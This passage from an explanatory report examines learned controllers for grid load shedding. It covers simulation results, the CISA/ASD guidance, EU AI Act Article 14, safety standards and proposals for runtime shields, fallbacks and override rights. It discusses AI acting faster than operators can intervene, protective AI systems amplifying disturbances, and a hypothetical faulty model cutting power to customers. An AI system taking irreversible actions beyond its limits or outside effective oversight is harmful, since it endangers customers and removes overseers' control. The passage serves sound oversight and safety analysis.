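| *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* | 14-bus grid with an opponent | A completed episode | No episodes completed, about 5% of steps survived |
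| *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* | Random perturbations at a 20% setting | The same model undisturbed | About 95% of the undisturbed survival time |
| *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* | Three faults absent from training | 43.24 seconds on average for a centralised controller | Stable after 7.05 to 11.58 seconds |
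| *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* | 500 unseen demand patterns | A business-as-usual policy with a negative average score | Best scores for the model trained on both goals |

On the 118-bus grids, the plain versions of the three algorithms survived between 1% and 15% of the time. The additions improved on this, but the result was still far below the one on 14 buses, and a national grid has thousands. The tests with disturbances also show how much a score depends on which disturbance the testers choose. The models facing an opponent needed only about two milliseconds per decision, so speed was not the obstacle.

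Some of the baselines are weak. The business-as-usual policy scored badly mainly because it did not adjust most generators as demand changed, so a model that could adjust them had an easy advantage. The comparison after short circuits is more impressive, but the slower centralised controller also stabilised the grid every time. Even if a model had no failures across all 500 demand patterns, its true failure rate could still be 0.6%, which would support no more than SIL 2.

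Human help can also make a model's results look better than what the model would achieve alone. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), people corrected the model's unsafe actions during training. The paper acknowledges that its training results include those corrections, so they do not by themselves establish that the model is safe without human help.

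All these results come from simulations. There appears to be no public record of a grid operator giving a learned model sole authority to disconnect customers in an emergency.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took part.

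The guidance is firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Its reasons are that they are unreliable and can invent information. It also mentions that developers usually build randomness into them, so the same input can produce different responses. This would undermine a proof test, because a model that closed the valve in the test might not close it in the emergency.

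For other kinds of AI, the guidance advises caution rather than a ban. It notes that some modern industrial controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. But when AI directly controls a process, problems can escalate before operators notice. The agencies therefore want plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems when the model performs badly.

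A human in the loop cannot help when an emergency leaves only two seconds to respond. For emergencies this fast, the practical choice is to leave the trip to a conventional controller and let the model work within that controller's limits. This is compatible with the guidance, which recommends a failsafe that returns the process to traditional automation or manual control.

The agencies also ask operators to know how a model's false alarms compare with the base rate of genuine ones, and to log its decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell whether the model or a technician opened a valve. They say it is still an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. They also say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but following their guidance is voluntary.

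### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding and classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) summarises the resulting duties, which include documentation, robustness, monitoring in service and human oversight. A conventional relay falls outside the Act if people wrote all its rules. The Act leaves most requirements for aircraft, trains and cars to the safety laws for those sectors.

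Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amending law that delayed the Article 73 reports moved that date to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

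An override that acts too fast for a person to intervene can probably still meet Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the article does not require a person to approve each action. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as permitting fully automated operation. If a learned model controls load shedding, operators could choose when to enable it, monitor its condition, switch it off and reconnect customers afterwards.

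Stopping a learned load-shedding controller must not leave the grid without load shedding, so "a safe state" has to mean that conventional relays take over. A system without this fallback would have difficulty meeting the article, because its stop button would remove the protection. Irreversible actions are also harder to justify, because the operator can neither prevent nor undo them.

The opposing argument is that oversight is effective only if it reduces risk, and a person who can stop the model only after it has acted cannot prevent its first mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer by dividing oversight into real-time intervention, systemic oversight of the model's behaviour over many decisions, and compliance oversight that enforces rules. A fast override leaves little room for real-time intervention, but engineers can still retrain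 or withdraw the model, and regulators can require them to.

Gaube and colleagues also warn against oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A company would be doing this if it named the control-room operator as the overseer of a two-second action. The engineers who set the limits and the managers who can withdraw the model are better candidates. How much of Article 14 naming them would satisfy will remain uncertain until regulators or courts rule on such a case.

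### Functional-safety standards for AI

Functional-safety standards, which engineers would normally use to prove that a system is reliable enough, offer no settled way to do so for a learned model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses AI in safety functions more fully. It distinguishes between technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

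Sharma and Pursiainen note that TR 5469 also covers non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls, which is the idea behind runtime assurance. They say a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, addresses whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can do so. Cars have a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800. CISA and ASD's ACSC find that international AI standards are still mostly written for office and business computing, and warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

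A designer who needs a SIL rating today can therefore claim it most easily for the conventional monitor and fallback, without claiming one for the model.

### Proposals for governing learned overrides

Sharma and Pursiainen propose to match the form of oversight to the task:

| Mode | Human role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Stabilising a grid within milliseconds |
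| Human on the loop | Monitors and can intervene | Predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Must approve the action | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Sets goals and limits | Managing a crisis |

This fits the time budget well, since the fastest actions get the least human involvement. However, Sharma and Pursiainen assign the prevention of cascading electrical failures to the fully automated mode, while also arguing that AI struggles with cascading failures unlike those in its training. These positions are compatible only if something other than the model guarantees safety. Sharma and Pursiainen do require predefined safety constraints and fallbacks, so safety depends more on the quality of those than on what the mode is called.

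*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a list of pre-approved actions for a learned model that defends factories against intruders. Each entry specifies what the action affects, how long it may last, who must approve it and how to undo it. The list could include "increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" but not "block suspicious traffic", which is too vague. An independent shield checks each action the model proposes and replaces any that breaks a rule with a harmless one.

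In 1,000 simulated attacks on a factory, intruders affected the physical process in 3.3% of cases with the learned model, 7.1% with adaptive rules and 24.7% with fixed defences. The model also raised 11 false alarms a day, compared with 22 for the adaptive rules. But this was a test of cybersecurity, and Ghanem left the factory's hardwired safety functions outside the model's reach, so the result supports the list and the shield but not a learned trip.

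In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) proposes also letting people outside the company pause an automated policy. Duty engineers could pause it for up to four hours, a city official for up to 72 hours and a civic board for up to 30 days. Each pause would switch the system to a fallback that engineers had already validated.

Mushkani simulated a day of power cuts in which, under the normal policy, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 5.61 times as much electricity, relative to demand, as other customers. With the override, the ratio fell to 0.69, while the total cut stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours. The data were synthetic and the normal policy was designed to disadvantage the vulnerable group, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of what would happen in a real city. The proposal does address who bears the harm when an override works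 correctly, a question engineers tend to overlook. It can change the policy before the next emergency action, though it cannot stop one that takes two seconds.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, object that people may have formal authority but no effective control during an incident, because AI can act faster than they can monitor, check and approve its actions. Protective AI systems might also reinforce one another's actions and amplify a disturbance. The reviewers admit that evidence of AI failures spreading between systems is sparse, and the Iberian blackout shows that conventional relays can also amplify a disturbance. But many of the safeguards that would restore control, including runtime assurance for infrastructure, are still prototypes or come from ordinary IT.

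One proposal is to measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone or something contains it. Suppose a faulty load-shedding model disconnects 1% of customers five times a second, and the operator needs 30 seconds to switch it off. Every customer will have lost power after 20 seconds. If a hardwired limit stops the model at 5% until a person approves more, the same fault disconnects only 5% of customers, however slowly the operator responds. A real emergency may require disconnecting far more than 5%, so the conventional relays have to stay in service to disconnect the rest.
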